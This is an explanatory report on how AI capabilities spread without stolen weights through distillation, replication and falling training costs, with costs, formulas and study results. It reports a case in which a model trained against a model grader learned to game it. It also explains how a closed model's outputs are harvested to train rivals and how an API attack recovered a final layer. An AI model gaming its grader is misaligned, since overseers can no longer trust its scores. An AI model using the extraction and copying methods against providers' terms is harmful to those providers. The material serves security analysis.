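# How fast AI capabilities spread without stolen weights: distillation, replication and falling costs

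## What model weights are and how a capability can spread without them

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly keep them closed, which means that customers can use a model through its owner's service, but the file that contains it stays on computers the owner controls. A thief who copies that file has the model. Rivals can also catch up without stealing the file, by training their own model on the closed model's answers, working out for themselves how its makers built it, or waiting until the same ability is cheap to produce. How much a developer gains by guarding the file depends on how fast rivals can catch up in these other ways.

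### Weights, training and the view from outside

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that passes data through many layers of simple connected units. Each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. A training program sets the weights by measuring how wrong the network's predictions are and adjusting them so that the next prediction is slightly better. After enough rounds, the weights contain whatever the model can do. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough suitable chips can run, copy and alter the model.

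Training has two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and picks up broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second, post-training, developers show the model worked examples of what they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they set the model tasks, score its attempts and adjust the weights towards whatever scored well. A growing share of recent progress has come from post-training and from letting models work for longer on each question. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer.

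The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it used. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶. A single chip doing a million billion operations a second would need nearly 16,000 years to match the Grok 4 figure.

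Customers use a closed model through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets their own programs send requests and receive outputs. They receive text, code or images, but can't see the weights, the training data or the training methods. Providers usually also hide the full reasoning trace or replace it with a summary. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can log it, refuse it, close the customer's account or withdraw the model altogether.

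With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can run the model privately and adapt it, and no provider can change their copy, but the developer permanently gives up control of the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, lists monitoring, filters and user bans among the safeguards that developers can no longer enforce once the weights are out. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but people who have the weights can often remove the refusals with further training.

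The most capable models at a given date make up the frontier. The public frontier includes only released models, and companies may have better ones that they have not released.

### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, called the weights an AI company's "crown jewels" because a thief who has them can run the model without paying to train it. Reproducing a frontier model requires computing power, data and training methods. Using a stolen one requires chips to run it on and the architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

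Someone who steals the weights also gets all of the model's skills at once, including any that nobody has thought to test, and can use them without the owner's monitoring. A rival who copies a capability by other means tends to get it piecemeal.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets only one version of the model, while the owner goes on to build the next. Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks the weights reveal the architecture but little else about how to make a better model, unless the owner trained the model on its own internal documents. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) are a little less sure. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, they note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them.

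Developers have a commercial reason to prevent the theft of weights. As models become more useful for cyberattacks or weapons work, the public gains a reason too. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Weights are also easier to protect than most of what an AI company knows. A frontier model's file is terabytes in size, so an attempt to copy it out of the company is conspicuous, and most of the people and programs that use the model never need to read the file itself.

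### Three routes that leave the weights where they are

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A rival needs a model of its own to train and access to the teacher's outputs, which any paying customer has. Since the teacher must already have the skill, distillation alone cannot advance the frontier, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but it can speed up the spread of capabilities that frontier models already have, including closed models. Distillation that breaks the teacher's terms of use or access rules is called unauthorised distillation, and some companies describe it as an attack or theft.

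Replication means reaching the same capability through one's own research and training, and it takes knowledge and a great deal of compute. The unpublished methods, data recipes and settings are called algorithmic secrets, and they are hard to confine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find them scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a conversation or a visible screen can be enough to leak one. Researchers can also carry them to a new employer. Sometimes the most useful thing a rival learns is that the capability is possible, an effect that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares to the four-minute mile. But a rival that knows this, or even roughly knows the method, still has a lot of work to do. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't use other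 developers' methods without further research.

A rival can also wait for algorithmic progress, the trend of researchers finding ways to reach a fixed capability with less training compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for language models fell roughly threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, while Epoch AI, working from frontier models, estimates about sixfold. At either rate, smaller companies can soon afford to reach a capability that only the richest could afford before. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took a little over a quarter of GPT-4's compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, it scores 148, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. A rival that waits still has to train a model, and a low compute figure may partly reflect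 distillation rather than algorithmic progress alone.

A rival can combine these routes. Suppose that one January a company releases the first model that can convert old banking programs from a language few people still use into working modern ones. Engineers at a rival learn that day that this is possible. From the model's price and speed and a few remarks at a conference, they guess that the company used reinforcement learning on thousands of old programs with automatic tests, so they start collecting programs and writing tests. Meanwhile, they buy access to the model, have it convert a large batch of programs, and train their own model on the results. Their model now converts easy programs correctly and gets hard ones right often enough to give reinforcement learning correct answers to reward. By the time they start the large training run in summer, newer chips and a couple of published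 techniques have halved its cost. By autumn, without stealing any weights, they have a model that can do the job.

The rival's success probably can't be credited to any single route. Without the purchased outputs it might have arrived in winter, and the same may be true without the conference gossip. Because the routes can partly replace one another, blocking one may delay a determined rival by less time than that route seems to save.

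Real cases are similarly unclear. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the researcher Nathan Lambert judged that Moonshot's much stronger model of July 2026 came mainly from the company's own scaling of data, algorithms and architecture, and that distillation from American models contributed relatively little at most. He was judging the finished model from outside the company.

### Matching, downloading and running cheaply

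In the banking story, a rival matches the frontier in autumn. If that rival keeps its model closed, there are two guarded models instead of one, and everyone else can use them only as their owners allow.

How soon anyone can download a model that matches the best closed ones also depends on whether a developer decides to publish its weights, and companies change their minds about that. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed models. Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones therefore reflect developers' willingness to publish as well as their skill.

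A model that anyone can download may still be too large for most people to run on their own hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Stored at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take more than forty cards. Most users would rent the machines instead. Epoch AI therefore separately tracks when models that fit on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 reach earlier frontier scores. It warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so these models may match the earlier frontier models in practice later than the scores suggest. Running costs also fall quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result fell by a factor of about five to ten each year.

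Which of these dates matters depends on the threat. A government that fears a rival state will care about when that state's own developers build a matching model, open or closed, since a state can do a lot with a closed model it controls. Anyone worried about criminals will care more about when people can download the model, because they can then remove its safeguards. The date when the model runs on cheap hardware matters most for people who can't pay for rented chips or don't want a cloud company to know what they are running.

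### Lead and lag

A rival's lag is the time between the frontier first reaching a level of capability and the rival reaching it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag of a model released on date D with score S as D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S. A developer's lead over a given rival is how long the developer has a capability before that rival has it too.

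Suppose the frontier scored 50 in January and 60 in June, and a rival scores 50 in June. The rival's lag is five months, but it won't necessarily reach 60 in November. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap (how long ago the frontier was at the rival's current level) from the forward-looking gap (how long the rival will take to reach the current frontier), and notes that the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on guesses about compute and talent. A developer deciding how hard to guard its newest model wants the forward-looking number but usually has only the backward-looking one. The lag also varies by skill, since a model can catch up at coding and stay behind elsewhere. If the leading developer has a better model that it has not released, a lag measured against the public frontier is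 too short.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about three months to about ten. The low figure comes from an Epoch AI comparison of October 2025. The high one is the upper estimate in *How far behind are open models?* for tests whose questions are not public.

### The puzzle

In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett argues that keeping weights secret achieves nothing worthwhile if others catch up within months anyway. Muffett's precedent is Unix, the operating system whose source code AT&T tried to control from the 1970s. Universities copied it regardless, and the secret stopped mattering in the mid-1990s, when the free system Linux became a credible replacement. Muffett concludes that developers should publish and try to stay ahead by moving faster. This may be right as advice on winning a market, but it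 doesn't address the worry that somebody will do harm with a stolen model during the months before an equivalent is free to download. AISI treats those months as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools without the safeguards.

Banerjee partly agrees with the sceptic, since nobody would pay much for stolen weights if a nearly equal model were free. But Banerjee stresses an exception for models that their owners use internally and have not released, especially those that speed up AI research. Outsiders cannot download such a model, and they cannot distil it because they cannot send it requests.

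The quantity to measure is the time between the day a thief would get the capability by stealing the weights and the day they would have had it anyway, by the fastest route open to them. That might not be long for a company with its own chips and researchers, but a group with neither has to wait until somebody publishes.

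## How one model is trained on another's outputs

To distil a closed model, a company needs access to the teacher, a student model to train and a large set of prompts. The student doesn't have to resemble the teacher internally. In January 2025 DeepSeek used data it had generated while building its R1 reasoning model to train six smaller models that anyone could download, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it had no reason to hide the procedure, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it in useful detail.

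### From prompts to a trained student

The prompts largely determine what the student learns, because it can only learn skills that appear in the teacher's answers. Good prompts are expensive. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) treats the number of prompts and the number of requests as separate limits, since a company that can afford another million requests may not have another million useful prompts. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), a small academic experiment, used 10,000 prompts: 3,000 on maths, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 open-ended. DeepSeek's final set had 804,745 samples, about half of them maths and a quarter code.

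The company then sends the prompts and stores the answers. Some will be wrong, so it often asks for several answers to each prompt and filters them. A program can compare a maths answer with a known solution, or run code against tests. For its reasoning data, DeepSeek kept only correct answers. It also removed reasoning that was hard to read because it mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Filtering means the student trains on better answers than the teacher produces on average. It happens on the company's own machines, so the provider can't see it.

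The next step is supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, the training program calculates the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer, then adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. DeepSeek made two or three passes through the whole set when training its students.

DeepSeek only fine-tuned its six small models, but companies with larger ambitions usually add reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek built R1, it fine-tuned its base model on the same 800,000 samples and then ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can produce good reasoning across many kinds of task, and expects companies that distil to need their own reinforcement learning.

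### Copying probabilities or copying text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and then software picks one, usually with some randomness. The student model can learn from the whole list of probabilities or only from the token that was picked.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the whole list. Their models classified images and sounds, and a year later Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wrote out the version for text:

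Matching loss = −Σⱼ Σₖ qⱼ(k) · log pⱼ(k)

A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce. Here j runs over the positions in the text, k runs over the tokens in the vocabulary, and each Σ means "add up over". Given the prompt and the text before position j, the teacher assigns probability qⱼ(k) to token k coming next, and the student assigns it pⱼ(k). The logarithm is natural. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

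Kim and Rush also trained students on finished text from the teacher:

Text loss = −Σⱼ log pⱼ(yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the token the teacher generated at position j. The formula no longer contains the teacher's probabilities and is now the ordinary loss for training a language model, applied to text the teacher generated.

Suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on the". The teacher gives "stove" a probability of 0.6, "hob" 0.3 and "table" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. With the matching loss, training moves the student's raw score for each word in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. That means +0.2 for "stove", +0.2 for "hob" and −0.4 for "table". Suppose instead that the student gets only the teacher's text, in which the next word is "stove". Training then treats "stove" as having probability 1 and the others as having 0, so the moves are +0.6,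 −0.1 and −0.5. This makes the student less likely to write "hob", even though the teacher would have used it three times in ten.

With enough samples, these errors average out. Kim and Rush note that the average text loss over many samples from the teacher equals the loss for matching its probabilities over whole texts. In their own translation experiments, they instead searched for something close to the teacher's most probable translation. But a student learns about rare alternatives slowly from samples. Hinton and colleagues describe a model that gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3. A student would need about a million samples to see the 3 once.

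Such small probabilities can carry a lot of information. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to read handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, which had been flattened so that the small ones counted for more. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned about them from the probability of "3" that the large network assigned to pictures of other digits.

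The provider of a closed model can withhold these probabilities by returning only text. Early APIs often returned them for at least the most likely tokens, but Libon and colleagues report that many providers have since restricted access. A rival can't calculate the matching loss without qⱼ(k), so it can only use the text loss. Epoch AI points out that "distillation" originally meant only training with the matching loss, though most people now use the word for both methods.

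A student can still learn without the teacher's probabilities, though it learns less from each answer. DeepSeek could have used its own model's probabilities, but its paper describes plain fine-tuning on text. Epoch AI says DeepSeek's student models had the full probabilities, which doesn't match the paper. Training on text also works with anything the teacher has written, no matter who prompted it. DeepSeek says it trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned from those answers without anyone at DeepSeek requesting them.

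### What a reasoning trace adds

One of the training samples printed in DeepSeek's paper is a math problem whose answer is 12, the only whole number that makes a certain sum an integer. A student model trained on "12" alone learns almost nothing it could use on another problem. The full sample includes the reasoning, which treats the terms as sides of triangles, sets up an equation, rechecks the steps because a result looks too simple, and confirms that 12 works. Each line follows from the previous one by a step small enough for the student to learn, and many of those steps turn up in other problems.

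The traces also contain far more text, and every token contributes a term to the text loss. DeepSeek's maths samples averaged about 6,100 tokens, compared with 1,400 for samples on general tasks such as writing and factual questions.

Jiang measured the effect by training the same student twice, once on answers that included the working and once on answers without it. The teacher wrote its working as part of the visible answer, with its separate thinking mode switched off. The student solved 67.8% of a set of competition maths problems when trained with the working and 31.4% when trained without it. Leaving out the working didn't harm its programming. Jiang's explanation is that a program already contains most of the reasoning behind it, whereas the final number in a maths answer does not. Part of the drop in maths may also come from the student learning to answer without working anything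 out, which would lower its score even if it knew how to solve the problems.

These results help explain why providers hide or summarise reasoning traces. They also suggest that hiding them protects some skills much better than others.

### The teacher as task writer, grader and demonstrator

Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of tasks, and a strong model can write them. For example, it might introduce a bug into a working program and write a test that fails until the bug is fixed. The student then practises fixing the program, and its attempts are scored by running the test. Libon and colleagues mention that some of the known distillation efforts collected tasks as well as answers. A student that practises on the teacher's tasks and is scored by tests can in principle surpass the teacher, which imitation alone doesn't allow.

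When no test can check an answer, a model can grade it. DeepSeek used its general-purpose model V3 as a grader in two ways. In the first, V3 received a question, a reference answer and the answer to be checked, and explained its analysis before marking the answer correct or incorrect. In the second, V3 compared two answers to the same question. DeepSeek ran each comparison four times, shuffling the order of the answers, and kept only the pairs with a clear difference. It used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a separate model that scored answers during reinforcement learning.

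Again, V3 was DeepSeek's own model, but any customer could send such requests to a closed model. The replies can be very short, and they lose little value if the provider hides the reasoning behind them. Once the customer has trained its own grader on the replies, it no longer needs the API.

However, a model is a less reliable grader than a test. DeepSeek found that when it trained against its helpfulness grader, the scores kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. The model was learning to produce whatever the grader scored highly. DeepSeek therefore used model graders only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps.

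Closed models also demonstrate how to use tools. A model working as an agent sends a command, such as a search or an instruction to run a program, reads the result and sends another. *Muted Distillation* (2026) divides each turn of such a session into a thought and a visible part that contains the command. The provider can hide the thought, but if the customer's own software carries out the command, the provider must send it in readable form. The customer can then record the sequence of commands and results and train a student on it.

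### When the student writes and the teacher scores

A student model trained on the teacher's text learns to continue the teacher's sentences, but in use it continues its own, including its mistakes. The teacher rarely makes these mistakes, so the training text contains few examples of how to recover from them.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write. As *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the student answers a prompt, and then both models compute their probabilities at every position in the student's answer. In the most common version each token gets a score:

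Score of a token = log q(y) − log p(y)

Here y is the token the student wrote, q(y) is the teacher's probability for it at that point, and p(y) is the student's. If the student in the kettle example writes "hob", the score is log(0.3/0.1), or about +1.1, and training makes "hob" more likely. If it writes "table", the score is log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6. A 6,000-token solution gets 6,000 scores, which show where the student went wrong, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it may get a single score at the end.

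Added up over many answers, this training minimises a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. At one position it is

Σₖ p(k) · log(p(k)/q(k))

with the same symbols as before. It is large when the student often writes tokens that the teacher would almost never write. It penalises the student much less for neglecting some of the teacher's alternatives, so the student tends to settle on a few things the teacher would do and may drop the rest.

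The calculation requires the teacher's probabilities for text it didn't generate. A typical closed API returns new text in response to a prompt but doesn't score an existing answer token by token. The full formula needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reduces this to the student's 16 most likely tokens, and the common version above needs only one number per position, but most closed APIs don't provide even that. So the teacher is normally an open-weight model or one that the company built itself. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a variant with several specialist teachers, in which each prompt goes to the teacher for its subject. A company could train one model for maths and another for code, then combine their skills in a single student.

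A rival can still send its student model's attempts to a closed model and ask for comments or a score, but this is much cruder than token-by-token feedback. The rival can only get token-by-token feedback from a teacher model whose weights it has, and the best of those usually trail the best closed models.

### What an API gives away about the weights

Distillation copies a model's behavior without revealing its weights. For a while, though, some APIs also exposed a few of the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in API requests, although they couldn't distinguish the exact weights from some mathematically equivalent versions. They also found the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, which indicates roughly how big a model is, and estimated that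 recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

Before the paper came out, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the technique or make it more expensive. Nobody could have run a copy of the model from what Carlini and colleagues recovered, because all the other layers were missing.

### What a distillation dataset costs

DeepSeek's 804,745 samples averaged 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). At that price, 4.3 billion tokens would cost about $172,000. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, and half as much for batched requests, according to the software directory TrustList (*GPT-6.2 Astra*).

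That figure covers only the samples DeepSeek kept. If a buyer had to pay for four answers for each one kept, the bill would be about $690,000. The prompts add little, since input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens and most questions are short.

| What the money pays for | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the dataset on rented chips, as DeepSeek did | 5,000 chip-hours | $10,000 |
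| Buying the same number of tokens at the batch price | 4.3 billion tokens | $86,000 |
| Buying them at the standard price | 4.3 billion tokens | $172,000 |
| Buying four answers for each one kept, standard price | 17.2 billion tokens | $690,000 |
| Turning DeepSeek's base model into R1 | 147,000 chip-hours | $294,000 |
| Training GPT-4 (reported) | | $78 million |

The standard-price dataset would cost about 1/450 of GPT-4's reported training cost, and even the version with four answers per sample would cost less than 1%. Fine-tuning the student takes little compute. Three passes through the data with the largest Qwen student, which has 32 billion weights, take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴, or 1,600 times as many.

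Distillation looks less economical when compared with the $294,000 cost of training R1 itself. That sum isn't much more than the bill for outputs at standard prices, and it paid for two large rounds of reinforcement learning as well as the dataset. But it assumes chips rented at $2 an hour and leaves out salaries, the base model and the experiments DeepSeek first ran on a smaller model. A company that buys outputs can probably skip many of those experiments, which may save it more than the reduction in chip-hours does.

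A buyer in late 2026 would also get less for the money than DeepSeek did. Providers of closed models generally charge for all the reasoning tokens a model produces, even when the customer sees only a summary, so some of the $172,000 would pay for text the buyer never receives.

The student also needs a good base model. DeepSeek pre-trained V3, the base for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 times as many as the distillation set contained. It avoided that expense for its six small students because Alibaba and Meta had already pre-trained the base models and published the weights.

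## How much capability distillation transfers

A cheap dataset is good value only if training on it greatly improves the student model. In 2023, student models mostly learned to imitate their teachers' style. Since 2025, students trained on reasoning traces have come close to the performance of far larger teachers in maths, but less close in other subjects.

### The 2023 imitation study

By the spring of 2023, several groups had trained small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that they performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* with three student models, the largest of which had 13 billion weights. They got most of their training data free, because ChatGPT's users had already posted tens of thousands of conversations online. Their largest training set had 150 million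 tokens.

In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the best student model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests with checkable answers, the students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The 13-billion-weight model scored 20 on a set of factual questions before distillation and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31.

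The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student model also used one 13% of the time before training and 81% after. When asked to compare two training algorithms, the best student followed the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its list was completely wrong. Crowd workers who don't know the subject can easily miss such errors.

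A narrower dataset worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the test, and training on them raised the same model's score from 20 to 27, which closed most of the gap. They concluded that a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, which uses perhaps a thousand times as much text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already knows. In their tests, using a bigger base model helped far more than adding more of ChatGPT's answers. They thought a company with a better base model was fairly safe from imitation, but that a competitor with an equally good base model could easily copy what the company had added by fine-tuning.

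### What changed with reasoning models

By 2025, free base models were much stronger, and teachers such as R1 wrote out thousands of tokens of working for each problem. DeepSeek's small students had both advantages. The table gives the percentage each model got right on three tests. AIME is a 30-problem exam for strong American school students, MATH-500 contains mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions on which experts with PhDs score about 70%. The scores come from *DeepSeek-R1*, except those for Alibaba's own chat version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues measured for *s1* (2025).

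| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion, of which 37 billion work on each token | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen chat version, not distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
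| GPT-4o, May 2024 | not published | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | not published | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o easily at maths, but scored 16 points lower on the science questions, which require more knowledge.

The students in these comparisons also got a lot of extra training in reasoning, so the comparisons don't show how much the teacher contributed. DeepSeek therefore trained the same 32-billion-weight base model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0 on AIME and 55.0 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 72.6 and 62.1 for the distilled version. So for a base model of this size, training on R1's worked solutions was considerably more effective than lengthy reinforcement learning alone.

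Muennighoff and colleagues got a large gain from very little data. They sent 59,000 questions to one of Google's Gemini models, which at the time returned its reasoning, and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning Qwen's 32-billion-weight chat model on those took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $14 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. The fine-tuned model solved 15 of 30 AIME problems, up from 8 before. Making it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped raised that to 17, one fewer than the Gemini model solved.

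Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial further gain, while choosing 1,000 carelessly lowered AIME scores by about 30 points on average. Only 54% of the chosen solutions reached the right answer. A thousand examples, nearly half of them wrong, can't have taught a model much mathematics. More likely, Qwen already had most of the knowledge and learned from Gemini to work longer and check its work, which fits the 2023 view of fine-tuning. DeepSeek's student, trained on 800 times as many examples, still did much better on AIME, so more data probably does help eventually.

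### The same student with and without the teacher

Several experiments from 2026 each trained one student model in different ways and compared the results. *The Distillation Game* (2026) used a Llama student with 3 billion weights, and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) included a Qwen student with 1.5 billion. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student to carry out tasks on websites.

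| Student and test | Before training (%) | Trained without the reasoning (%) | Trained with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, primary-school word problems | 0.8 | 3.4 | 52 to 55 |
| Llama, competition maths | 1.0 | 11.3 | 12 to 16 |
| Qwen, primary-school word problems | | 6.1 | 74.9 |
| Qwen, competition maths | | 10.4 | 44.2 |
| Web agent, tasks completed | | 33.6 | 41.5 |

The ranges for Llama cover three teacher models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which produced almost the same results on the easy problems. The enormous gain on those problems is somewhat misleading, because a model that gets under 1% of primary-school problems right is probably failing to set out an answer at all, and almost any worked examples would fix that. On the harder problems, training on the traces raised scores by one to five points more than training on the answers alone.

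The student's starting point seems to matter more than the choice of teacher. In the trace-rewriting study, a 3-billion-parameter Llama reached only 15.4% on competition maths, about a third of what the smaller Qwen scored after the same kind of training. The web agent kept four-fifths of its score without any of the teacher's reasoning, presumably because it learns mostly from the teacher's visible actions, as Jiang found for code.

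In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) studied what distilling a teacher model adds for a rival that also does its own reinforcement learning. They trained a range of small models on the same maths questions using distillation, reinforcement learning, or one and then the other. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case, and the combination beat both.

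That seems to contradict DeepSeek's result, where the distilled model won easily. A likely reason is that Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a 14-billion-weight Qwen model as the teacher. It had itself learned by reinforcement learning on the same kind of problems, so a student could probably learn less from it than from R1. Model size also matters. DeepSeek had earlier tried pure reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights and got no meaningful improvement on AIME, because their answers just grew longer and more repetitive.

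Distillation and reinforcement learning complement each other because they change a model in different ways. Training on a teacher's text raises the probability of many approaches the student would rarely have tried, including some it can't yet carry out reliably. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation improved pass@k for large k more than reinforcement learning did, while reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy more. Reinforcement learning needs correct attempts to reward, so it can build on a problem the student solves once in fifty tries but not on one it never solves.

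DeepSeek's smallest student model still had room to improve after distillation. It scored 28.9% on AIME with single attempts, but 52.7% when the testers took the most common answer from 64 attempts. DeepSeek thought adding reinforcement learning could improve its students substantially.

If a company plans to do reinforcement learning anyway, the benefit of distillation is how much better its final model is than it would have been without the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues compared two versions of a 3-billion-weight Llama after reinforcement learning, and the one that had first trained on a teacher's traces was still clearly better. They tested only maths, and lacked the resources to run the combined training on anything larger.

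### When a better teacher stops helping

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied distillation during pre-training, where the student matches the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary web text. They trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicted the student's loss to within about 1%:

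L_S = L_T + M · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss when it predicts real text, and L_T is the teacher's, so lower is better for both. N is the number of weights in the student and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants. The second term is the student's shortfall, which shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The multiplier M depends on the teacher:

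M = L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T/(d·L̃))^(1/f)]^(−c₁·f)

Here L̃ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c₁, d and f are further positive constants. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but M rises, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. If a new teacher's loss is 0.2 lower and the student's shortfall grows by 0.1, the student's loss still falls by 0.1. If the shortfall grows by 0.3, the student's loss rises by 0.1. Researchers call it the capacity gap when a better teacher produces a worse student. A larger student that trains for longer can benefit from a better teacher before this happens.

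The formula also shows when distillation is worthwhile. With enough data and compute, ordinary training always catches up, because the student learns directly from real text instead of the teacher's imperfect version of it. Distillation is more efficient only if the budget is below a certain threshold, which grows with the size of the student, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer that wants just one model and would have to train the teacher first does better to put all its compute into training the model directly.

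A rival that distils a closed model automatically meets the last condition, because somebody else has already paid to train the teacher. But the rival gets only the teacher's text, not its probabilities, and it wants reasoning skills more than accurate predictions of web pages. The general pattern may still apply to this case, but the exact thresholds probably don't.

In the web-agent study, giving the teacher a larger thinking budget also made the student worse, lowering its score from 41.5% to 24.4%. The researchers suggested a different reason, though: the teacher seemed to do more of its reasoning out of sight and write less of it down.

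### How much compute distillation saves

In April 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho asked whether distillation could make up for having a tenth of a leading company's compute. Ho tentatively concludes that it reduces the compute needed several-fold for a broad set of skills and far more for narrow ones, so it would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

Ho begins with the R1 students, which needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach a given GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score. The table of R1 students gives a rough idea of why the savings differ. On MATH-500, the student with 1.5 billion weights matched the 32-billion-weight chat model with about a twentieth of the weights. On GPQA Diamond, matching the chat model took a student with 7 billion weights, a little over a fifth as many. Compute is roughly proportional to weights times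 tokens, so the savings in compute would be the same as the savings in weights if the models had trained on equal amounts of text. But the two smallest students started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised in maths, which inflates the saving on MATH-500.

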